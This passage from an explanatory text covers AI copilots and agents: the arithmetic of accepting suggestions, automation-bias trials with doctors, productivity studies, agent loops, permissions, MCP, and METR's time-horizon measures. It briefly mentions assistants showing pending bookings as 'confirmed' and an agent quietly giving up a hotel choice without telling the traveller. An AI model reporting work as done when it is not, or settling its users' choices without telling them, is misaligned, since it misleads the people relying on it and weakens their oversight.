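A suggestion is right with probability p. The user accepts a right suggestion with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Accepting a right suggestion saves her s seconds, and accepting a wrong one loses her L seconds. She spends r seconds reading each suggestion.

In an invented example, 70 percent of a copilot's suggestions are right. A programmer spends five seconds reading each suggestion. She accepts 90 percent of the right ones, which saves her a minute each time, and 20 percent of the wrong ones, each of which takes five minutes to find and repair. On average, she saves 0.7 × 0.9 × 60 = 37.8 seconds per suggestion and loses 0.3 × 0.2 × 300 = 18 seconds. Subtracting the reading time leaves a net gain of 14.8 seconds per suggestion.

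After a few weeks of mostly good suggestions, she may stop reading closely. If she accepts half of the wrong ones, the time lost to mistakes rises to 45 seconds and her net gain becomes a net loss of 12.2 seconds, even though the copilot is as accurate as before. With these numbers, the copilot loses her more time than it saves once she accepts more than about 36 percent of its mistakes.

| Change to the first example | Expected gain per suggestion |
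|---|---|
| None | 14.8 seconds |
| She accepts half of the wrong suggestions | −12.2 seconds |
| She reads for 15 seconds and accepts only 5 percent of the wrong ones | 18.3 seconds |
| She accepts half of the wrong ones, but each costs only 30 seconds | 28.3 seconds |

Reading a copilot's suggestion slowly is worth the extra time when a mistake would have serious consequences, but skimming is sensible for something like the wording of a lunch invitation.

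A better copilot can also make reading its suggestions seem like a waste of time. If 98 percent of suggestions are right, the programmer saves 46.7 seconds per suggestion by reading them as she did at first, and 52.8 seconds by accepting everything unread. Accepting everything is reasonable if she repairs the mistakes herself, but not if they harm a patient or a customer, because her calculation leaves out their losses. People who approve an agent's actions face the same temptation, and nobody can undo some of those actions.

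Mozannar and colleagues use a related formula to decide when a copilot should stay silent. It should hide a suggestion if the chance of acceptance is below

P* = (reading time + waiting time) / (writing time after a refusal − editing time after an acceptance)

If reading takes five seconds and waiting takes one, while writing takes 60 and editing takes 20, the threshold is 6/40, or 15 percent. In past data from 535 programmers, the method could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and the programmers would have rejected 95 percent of those anyway. The method can spare people useless interruptions, but it offers little protection against plausible mistakes, because the formula has no separate term for a wrong suggestion that someone accepts and discovers a month later.

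### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias raises b in the formula. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before language models, and some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half could see the unaltered recommendations.

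Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those with flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

The trial had no group without AI. The doctors who saw errors also missed out on three correct recommendations, so part of the gap may come from losing that help rather than from the errors themselves. Every doctor had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it wasn't enough.

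In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw the answer from a system called CORA, with the passages it cited, and could change their own. Recording the doctors' own answers first makes the effect of the advice easier to see. CORA can search its library up to three times before it answers, much as an agent would, but it served as a copilot because the doctors made the final choice.

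Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. They switched in 64 percent of the cases where CORA was right and they were wrong, and gave up the right answer in 35 percent of the cases where CORA was wrong and they were right. These rates are close to a and b in the formula, although they cover only cases where the doctor and CORA disagreed.

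The citations appeared to have a large effect. When doctors thought a cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so doctors who already found the wrong answer tempting may have been more likely to think the passage supported it. Still, a cited passage can be about the right disease without proving the answer, and a busy reader can easily miss the difference.

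Overall, the doctors were no more accurate than CORA alone. They caught some of its mistakes but also rejected some of its good advice.

Deference varied widely in other experiments. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found much less of it. Automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7 percent of cases, and participants were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found much more. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very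 experienced ones.

So there is no single rate of automation bias to put into the formula, and an organisation has to measure it among its own staff. The acceptance rate isn't enough, because a high rate could mean that the copilot is excellent or that users are inattentive. Hutchison and colleagues tested for the bias more directly by inserting wrong lines into the suggestions, such as one that counted down where the student needed to count up, and recording who accepted them. Students who pressed tab to accept suggestions more often also tended to accept more of the wrong lines (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean a perfect match). Part of this correlation is expected, since anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept the wrong lines too. A hospital could run the same test, as long as it caught the inserted errors before they reached a patient.

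### Do copilots save time?

GitHub reported an early randomised trial, cited by Mozannar and colleagues, in which 95 participants wrote a web server. Those with Copilot took about half as long as those without it. The tool only completed code, and everyone did the same small, self-contained task. Later field experiments found that such tools raised productivity by about 26 percent, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026).

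The research organisation METR found instead that AI slowed down more experienced developers. Between February and June 2025, 16 open-source developers worked through 246 tasks from projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). De Moor and colleagues point out that the developers had thought AI made them about 20 percent faster. However, the study tested more than suggestions. The tools included Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, and Demirer and colleagues classify the tools as agentic.

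METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Developers from the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 percent faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. TFD (2026) independently reanalyzed the experiment in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

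METR considers its own figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The first trial's slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, and the second trial gives only weak evidence of the size of the improvement.

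Demirer and colleagues examined whether faster coding leads to more finished software. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on more than 100,000 developers' use of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The study wasn't randomised, so some developers may have adopted a tool just as they started a busy project, although the two groups' trends didn't differ before adoption.

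| Tools adopted | Commits (saved sets of changes) | Releases (versions packaged for users) |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion only | +36% | +10% |
| Completion, plus agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone | +180% | +30% |

Code completion alone increased the number of lines of code written by 228 percent, but most of the extra code did not lead to more releases. New apps became more common in four large app marketplaces, but their total use did not increase.

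Demirer and colleagues argue that the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release, limit the gains from faster coding. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and human effort, so neither replaces the other well. In their model, if human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code can multiply the output of the next stage by at most (1 − θ) to the power −1/3, where θ is the percentage rise in that output from 1 percent more code. If θ were 0.5, the limit would be 1.26, a gain of 26 percent. The model does not measure quality, and developers can move their time from writing to reviewing, but it explains why a team with a fast copilot can end up with a long queue of unreviewed code.

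### When a person's acceptance is a real check

That queue leaves people less time to read. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it may have made the resulting errors more severe. If an employer gives staff a copilot and then doubles their workload, they will probably check much less.

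Reviewers also need to know the subject. Experience helped the radiologists considerably but did not fully protect them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. Yet people with the least knowledge have the most to gain from a copilot. The traveller can tell that a midnight arrival is a bad idea, but if she reads in the draft that she doesn't need a visa, she may have no reason to doubt it.

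She has to be able to check the output in the time she has. A flight time takes a few seconds to check, while a summary of a long contract may take as long to verify as the contract takes to read. According to the same review, people defer more when output is harder to verify, and adding an explanation does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. A link to the airline's page showing the fare and arrival time is more useful than a paragraph on why the copilot chose the flight.

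Finally, she must be free to refuse. If her employer requires a written reason whenever she deviates from the copilot's itinerary but not when she accepts it, her acceptance is weak evidence that she agreed. Habit can also limit her freedom. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who feels that way can still reject a draft, but she will be more reluctant to if she then has to write it herself.

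## How an agent plans and acts in a loop

An agent carries out its own suggestions, one after another, until it finishes or something stops it. One request can therefore lead to dozens of actions, many of which the user never had in mind.

### The loop in symbols

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the decision loop as three equations:

aₜ = π(hₜ)

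oₜ = E(aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

The history hₜ is all the information the agent has at step t. At the start, it contains only the task. The decision function π, in practice a language model, reads the history and picks an action aₜ, which is a tool call with its details filled in, such as a flight search for Manchester, Vienna and Monday. The environment E, which is whatever the tools act on, returns an observation oₜ, such as a list of fares. The symbol ⊕ means the software adds the action and the observation to the end of the history, which the model reads at the next step.

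The model stays the same throughout, but it can respond to a sold-out flight because the history now includes the failed booking. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software has to shorten a history that grows too long. If the software cuts the oldest text first, it may remove the budget the agent received at the start.

The environment is less passive than the second equation makes it look. Other customers keep buying airline seats while the agent works, so the same search can find a seat at 10:00 and none at 10:05.

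Kim and colleagues give an example from PlanCraft, a set of planning puzzles based on the video game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, the agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone onto a grid in the pattern the recipe requires, and then crafts the wall. It can't place the stone properly until it has seen the result of the recipe search.

Not every task needs a loop. Kim and colleagues call a task agentic if

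(best result with a loop − best result from a single answer) / best result with a loop > δ

where δ is a threshold that depends on the task. Suppose that the best possible agent would book 80 percent of work trips correctly, and that the best single answer, written without looking anything up, would be right for 20 percent. The gain is (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 0.75. For translating the client's invitation, the figures might be 96 and 95 percent, a gain of about 0.01, and a loop would add cost for almost nothing. Kim and colleagues note that better models may come to solve some of today's agentic tasks in one go. That seems unlikely for booking, since no amount of training can tell a model which seats are free next Monday.

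### The parts of an agent and when it stops

A simple travel agent could run on the following instructions, written here in pseudocode, a mixture of English and programming:

```
history = instructions + task
repeat at most 40 times:
    if someone has pressed stop, or the money has run out:
        stop and report what is unfinished
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finished":
        if the bookings match the task: stop and report success
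        otherwise: observation = what is wrong
    else if action is "ask the traveller":
        observation = her answer
    else if permissions forbid the action, or she refuses it:
        observation = "not allowed"
    else:
        observation = result of running the tool call
    history = history + action + observation
    if history is too long: shorten it
stop and report what is unfinished
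```

The 40-step limit exists because a model may keep trying a booking page that doesn't work. Whether there is a stop button depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their Index, but none for four others that act autonomously.

The history begins with the developer's standing instructions, such as "prefer refundable fares", and the traveller's request. The model only produces text. To book a flight, it writes the name of a tool and the values the tool needs in an agreed format. Ordinary software reads this text, sends the request to the airline and adds the reply to the history. A company can therefore block a payment in that software whatever the model writes, which is more dependable than instructing the model not to pay.

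Permissions are rules in an agent's software that allow an action, forbid it or make it wait for a person's approval. Staufer and colleagues describe three developer tools that ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

An agent can do only what its tools allow, and restricting them tightly has drawbacks. In The Business Times' *Last to board*, a reporter asked Tara, the assistant of the Indian travel company Ixigo, for a trip to the first two days of a conference in Mumbai. Tara offered flights a week too early. Ixigo's co-founder Rajnish Kumar explained that Tara had not found the conference dates because the company had restricted it to certain sources. He defended the restriction, saying that "the more tools you give AI, the more non-deterministic it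 becomes". The reporter also had to select the flight, enter his details, choose seats and pay, so Tara was a copilot when judged by who puts the output into effect.

Memory can hold material that would otherwise fill up the history. InteRecAgent, a research system that Lin and colleagues describe, keeps its list of candidate items in a separate store, where each tool narrows it. An AI travel agent could search 3,000 hotels this way without the model reading every description. Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next, which is a form of learning.

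### Making a plan and changing it

An agent asked to "get me to Vienna by nine on Tuesday" has to split the request into subgoals, such as finding a flight, finding a hotel and updating the calendar, because no single tool can do all of it. These subgoals depend on each other, because the flight determines which nights the traveler needs a hotel, and both have to fit within the 900-euro budget.

Many agents plan as they go, using a pattern called ReAct that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model alternates between reasoning and acting. For example, it might write that the cheapest flight lands after midnight, call a search tool to find an earlier one, read the fares and reason again. Lin and colleagues consider this effective for open-ended requests but warn that a misguided early step can lead to further errors.

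Other agents write the whole plan before carrying it out. InteRecAgent's model writes a complete sequence of tool calls, and software runs them in order without calling the model again after each one. This resembles a workflow, except that the model writes it for a single request. A person can read the plan before any step runs, which isn't possible with ReAct. But a plan that includes a particular flight is useless once that flight has sold out. A sensible compromise for the Vienna trip would be to plan first, show the traveller the plan, and return to the model whenever a step fails.

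In a third pattern, the same model or another one checks each draft or action for mistakes and sends its comments back into the loop. Designers often combine the patterns. For example, an agent may plan first and check its result before handing it over.

After a failed step, the agent can try again, find a substitute or ask the traveller to relax a requirement. Trying again is safe for a search but not always for a purchase. If the airline's site stops responding during payment, the agent should check whether a booking exists before it pays again, or the traveller may get two tickets.

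The agent also has to establish that it has finished, and its own claim to have done so is poor evidence. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) warns that assistants can show a booking as "confirmed" while it is still pending. It also repeats a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy. A proper check would retrieve the booking from the hotel's system and compare the city, dates, name and price with the request. Code written by an agent is easier to check, because programmers can run it and see whether it works.

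### The Vienna trip in ten steps

The trip could go as follows. All the times and prices are invented.

| Step | Action | Observation | Who would leave this to the traveller? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invitation and her calendar | Meeting on Tuesday at nine; free from eleven on Monday | Engine | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Search for flights and hotels | Cheapest flight lands after midnight; direct flight lands Monday at 17:10, 430 euros return; hotel beside the office, 360 euros | Engine, apart from the ranking | Nothing to undo |
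| 3 | Reserve the hotel | Reservation number | Engine and copilot | Yes, free until Sunday |
| 4 | Buy the direct flight | Sold out; no charge | Engine and copilot | Nothing to undo |
| 5 | Search for flights again | Flight via Frankfurt lands at 18:20, 560 euros return; total now 920 | Engine, apart from the ranking; copilot, until she asks for a new draft | Nothing to undo |
| 6 | Search for hotels under 340 euros | Hotel 15 minutes from the office, 290 euros | Same as step 5 | Nothing to undo |
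| 7 | Reserve the cheaper hotel and cancel the first | Both confirmed | Engine and copilot | The new reservation, yes; the old room, only if it is still free |
| 8 | Buy the flight via Frankfurt | Non-refundable ticket | Engine and copilot | No |
| 9 | Look up both bookings | City, dates and name match; total 850 euros | Engine and copilot | Nothing to undo |
| 10 | Enter the times in her calendar and email them to the client | Entry saved, email sent | Engine, all of it; copilot, sending the email | The entry, yes; the email, no |

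The flight in step 4 is sold out, and the replacement costs 130 euros more. That puts the trip 20 euros over the limit, so the agent gives up the hotel beside the office. With a travel site or a copilot, the traveller would have made that choice, and she might have preferred to pay the 20 euros herself or ask her manager. The agent has followed its instructions and may never tell her that there was a choice.

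The agent reserves cancellable rooms before it buys a non-cancellable ticket, so a failure in step 4 costs nothing. If it had bought a non-refundable room first, the change of plan would have wasted 360 euros. The best single place for an approval prompt is just before step 8, when the traveller can still refuse everything for free.

To plan this way, an agent has to know which steps it can undo. According to The Business Times, travel companies often write their cancellation rules in plain text instead of a standard format that agents can easily interpret. An agent that misreads "free cancellation until 48 hours before arrival" will treat a booking as cancellable when it isn't.

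### How agents reach the outside world

Agents mostly act through programming interfaces, sets of requests that one company's software accepts from another's. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes a real purchase made this way. An agent from Booked AI found a flight through Travelport, which connects travel sellers to airlines. The customer confirmed the flight and fare in a conversation with the agent. The agent then paid with a substitute for the card number, while another company kept the real number in a secure store. Mastercard's system linked the payment to what the customer had approved and would have blocked a payment that didn't match. The airline then issued the ticket.

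The check in that sequence works even if the model is wrong. If the agent had tried to buy a different flight, the payment would have failed. But this was a single transaction among companies that had arranged to work together, so it shows only that the method can work.

Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application with a service. Ten applications and 50 services would need 500 connectors. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, each application and service implements one standard, so the same example takes 60 pieces of software. A hotel chain would run an MCP server offering tools such as "search rooms" and "reserve room", with a description of each. The agent's software passes the descriptions to the model, sends the model's tool calls to the server and returns the results to the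 model. In older versions, the agent's software and the server first opened a session and exchanged lists of what each supported. If the connection dropped, they lost the session's contents, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol. The July 2026 version removed sessions.

Developers have adopted MCP quickly. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), who both maintain the protocol, report in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that its software kits were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads overstate use because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. Still, 20 of the 30 agents in the 2025 Index supported MCP, although their developers often promoted their own connectors.

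*What's New in MCP in 2026* (2026), an article in the Strategize Your Career newsletter for software engineers, explains that a server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, so that the agent's software can ask for approval before using it. The label is useful, but whoever runs the server writes it, so a company that relies on a stranger's server should probably decide for itself which tools need approval.

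If no interface exists or the agent's developer can't access it, an agent can operate a website as a person would, by clicking, typing and moving between pages. All five browser agents in the Index work this way. This method can be slow. In Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a reporter asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún. The agent took 21 minutes to find one for 767 dollars, then stopped for the traveller's details and again for permission to buy. Google's AI Mode, a search tool that leaves the booking to the user, found a flight 138 dollars cheaper in under ten seconds. Meta's Muse agent found the same fare in three minutes. One search can't establish average performance, but it shows that more autonomy doesn't guarantee a faster or cheaper result.

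An agent that controls a screen can use a website without an agreement with its owner, and some owners object. PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own* reports that United Airlines has blocked unauthorised outside agents from booking its flights, a month after the bank JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from acting in customers' accounts. Airbnb is building its own agent. Access to a booking system may therefore depend as much on who made the agent as on how well it works.

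### What people use agents for

Travel is only a small part of agent use. The Business Times cites a McKinsey survey in which 90 percent of travel executives said their organisations used generative AI in some form, but only 2 percent said they had deployed agentic AI widely.

The most detailed public figures on what agents do come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic used its model Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through Anthropic's programming interface. Nearly half were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance, e-commerce and other uses each accounted for no more than a few percent.

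Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as involving no person, but it sometimes classified a call as involving a person when none was involved. The 73 percent is therefore an upper limit, and at least a quarter of the calls probably ran with nobody involved.

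The figure for irreversible actions is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of an agent's calls are searches, readings and small edits, so irreversible calls can be rare even if many tasks contain one. In the Vienna trip, two of the ten steps include an irreversible action, and one of those is the main purpose of the task. If a task took 50 calls and each had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a third of tasks would include at least one such call (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ = 0.33). In practice, these calls probably cluster in certain kinds of task. Anthropic could not measure this because it saw each call in isolation and could not reliably group them into complete tasks.

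Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, while trading cryptocurrency autonomously averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Claude had no fixed criteria for these scores, and Anthropic considers them suitable only for comparing actions with each other. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real or part of a test.

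The sample is also limited to one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, a programming agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times, while an agent that makes one restaurant reservation may count only a few times. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work later.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The agent often stopped by itself. In 35 percent of those cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval.

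Later data suggest that people are delegating more. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes use of Claude as shifting from conversations towards long-running agentic tasks. It rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of work. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single request in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points among sessions using only Sonnet models, which supports the view of Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a design decision.

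### Recommendation engines built from agents

Developers also put agents inside recommendation engines. Lin and colleagues sort the resulting systems into seven levels of autonomy. The travel examples in this table are invented.

| Level | Kind of engine | On a travel site |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Passive ranking | Ranks hotels from past clicks |
| L1 | Conversational | Answers "somewhere quieter" with a new list |
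| L2 | Retrieval-augmented | Looks up reviews before it answers |
| L3 | Tool-driven | Chooses among a price filter, a map and a ranking model |
| L4 | Single-agent planner | Splits the request into steps, checks the results and searches again |
| L5 | Several agents | One agent proposes hotels and another criticises them |
| L6 | Society of agents | A hypothetical endpoint |

Lin and colleagues counted about 30 papers on such engines from 2024 and roughly three times as many from 2025. More than 40 percent of the papers they reviewed describe systems at L4. Paper counts are weak evidence of how many such engines the public uses.

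The agent often works with the older ranking model instead of replacing it. AgentDR, one of the systems reviewed, leaves the ranking of the full catalogue to conventional engines, which do it with less computation. The language model then combines their lists and assesses which items could substitute for or complement each other. On a travel site, it might infer that a traveller who has just booked a hotel in Vienna needs transport from the airport, not a second hotel.

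Many of these systems still produce only a ranked list. The scale mostly measures how much work goes into the recommendation, so an L4 engine may plan, search 20 times and correct itself, but still leave the booking to the traveller.

The extra steps make the list harder to check. If the agent misreads the dates at the start, every later search will use the wrong week, but the final ten hotels will still look reasonable. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the agent's whole sequence of steps as well as its final recommendations. For the travel site, that means recording each search and its dates so that an inspector can compare them with the traveller's request.

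## How agents fail: chained errors and unauthorised actions

An agent that misreads a date at the start of a task can carry out every later step properly and still book the wrong week. Its chance of finishing a job correctly depends on how many steps the job has, how often each one goes wrong and how many of its mistakes it corrects. An agent can also do something nobody asked for or allowed, such as making a payment or deleting a file. That is often worse than leaving the job unfinished, because someone then has to deal with the result.

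### Twenty steps at 95 percent

Suppose a trip takes an agent 20 steps and it gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If one unrepaired mistake is enough to spoil the trip, the agent succeeds 0.95²⁰ of the time, or 36 percent. If it catches and repairs four mistakes in five, only 1 percent of its steps leave a lasting mistake, and it succeeds 0.99²⁰ of the time, or 82 percent. The general formula is:

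P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

Here e is the chance of a mistake at each step, c is the share of mistakes the agent repairs, and n is the number of steps.

| Steps | Success if the agent repairs nothing | Success if it repairs four mistakes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

This arithmetic assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next, but real mistakes tend to cluster. An agent may handle most airlines' websites perfectly but make repeated mistakes on one. Suppose that half of all trips are easy and half are hard, and that the agent gets 99.9 percent of steps right on easy trips and 90.1 percent on hard ones. The average is still 95 percent per step, but the agent now completes 98 percent of the easy trips and 12 percent of the hard ones. That is 55 percent overall, compared with 36 percent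 without clustering.

Agents repair some mistakes more often than others, because they can only repair a mistake they notice. An airline's system returns an error if a flight is sold out, so the agent looks for another, but it still issues a booking reference if the agent books the wrong Tuesday. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) compared records of failed runs by a version of GPT-4 with those of a newer model, and found that the newer model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the action that had failed. But agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information unprompted.

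### METR's time horizon

METR, which ran the programmer trials described earlier, also produces the best-known measure of how long a task agents can complete. This measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

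P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added that December, reached 4 hours 49 minutes. On the larger suite that METR now uses, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to a summary article, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on the larger suite unreliable.

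Estimates of shorter horizons are approximate too. When METR (2026) re-estimated the same models with the larger task suite, the estimated horizon rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and 11 percent for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4. The switch also shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

METR published its newest update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities, in the second half of its title, as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.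 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR acknowledges that a horizon shows little about other work. Its main suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The human times come from people new to the task, so someone familiar with the project might finish a two-hour task much faster. Agents also do considerably worse when METR scores their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

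### Lower success rates in real work

The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one.

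Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real tasks that agents can complete. He has a good case about current performance, since 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks is far below what most readers would expect from a 12-hour horizon. But METR had said that its tasks were cleaner than real work, and OpenAI's numbers are improving quickly, having been 23 and 13 percent in March.

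A company also has to find the failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Such mistakes are easier to miss than a failure that stops the agent with an error message.

### Ord's half-life

Half the time isn't often enough for booking a flight. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from the 50 percent horizon to the length of task an agent can complete 80 or 99 percent of the time. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the time a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this rate of failure the hazard. If the hazard is constant, success halves at regular intervals, like a radioactive substance, and the 50 percent horizon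 is the agent's half-life:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate p is:

Tₚ = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

An agent's 80 percent horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, should be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.322. For 99 percent the factor is 0.0145, so an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person less than nine minutes.

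This is the 20-step calculation with minutes instead of steps. Ord saw the fit with METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also warned that the model might not hold for other kinds of task.

The ratio of the two horizons gives a quick test. The figures below all come from METR's original suite. The GPT-5 figures are taken from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results.

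| | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result is close enough to the prediction that the difference could be noise, as Ord noted at the time. For Opus 4.5, a constant hazard would give an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value, so a buyer who used Ord's factor would have trusted it with tasks that were far too long. Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons (a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25), so assuming a constant hazard seems to overestimate the 80 percent horizons of other models too.

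### Does the risk fall during a task?

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ is a length of time that stretches or shrinks the curve. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37.

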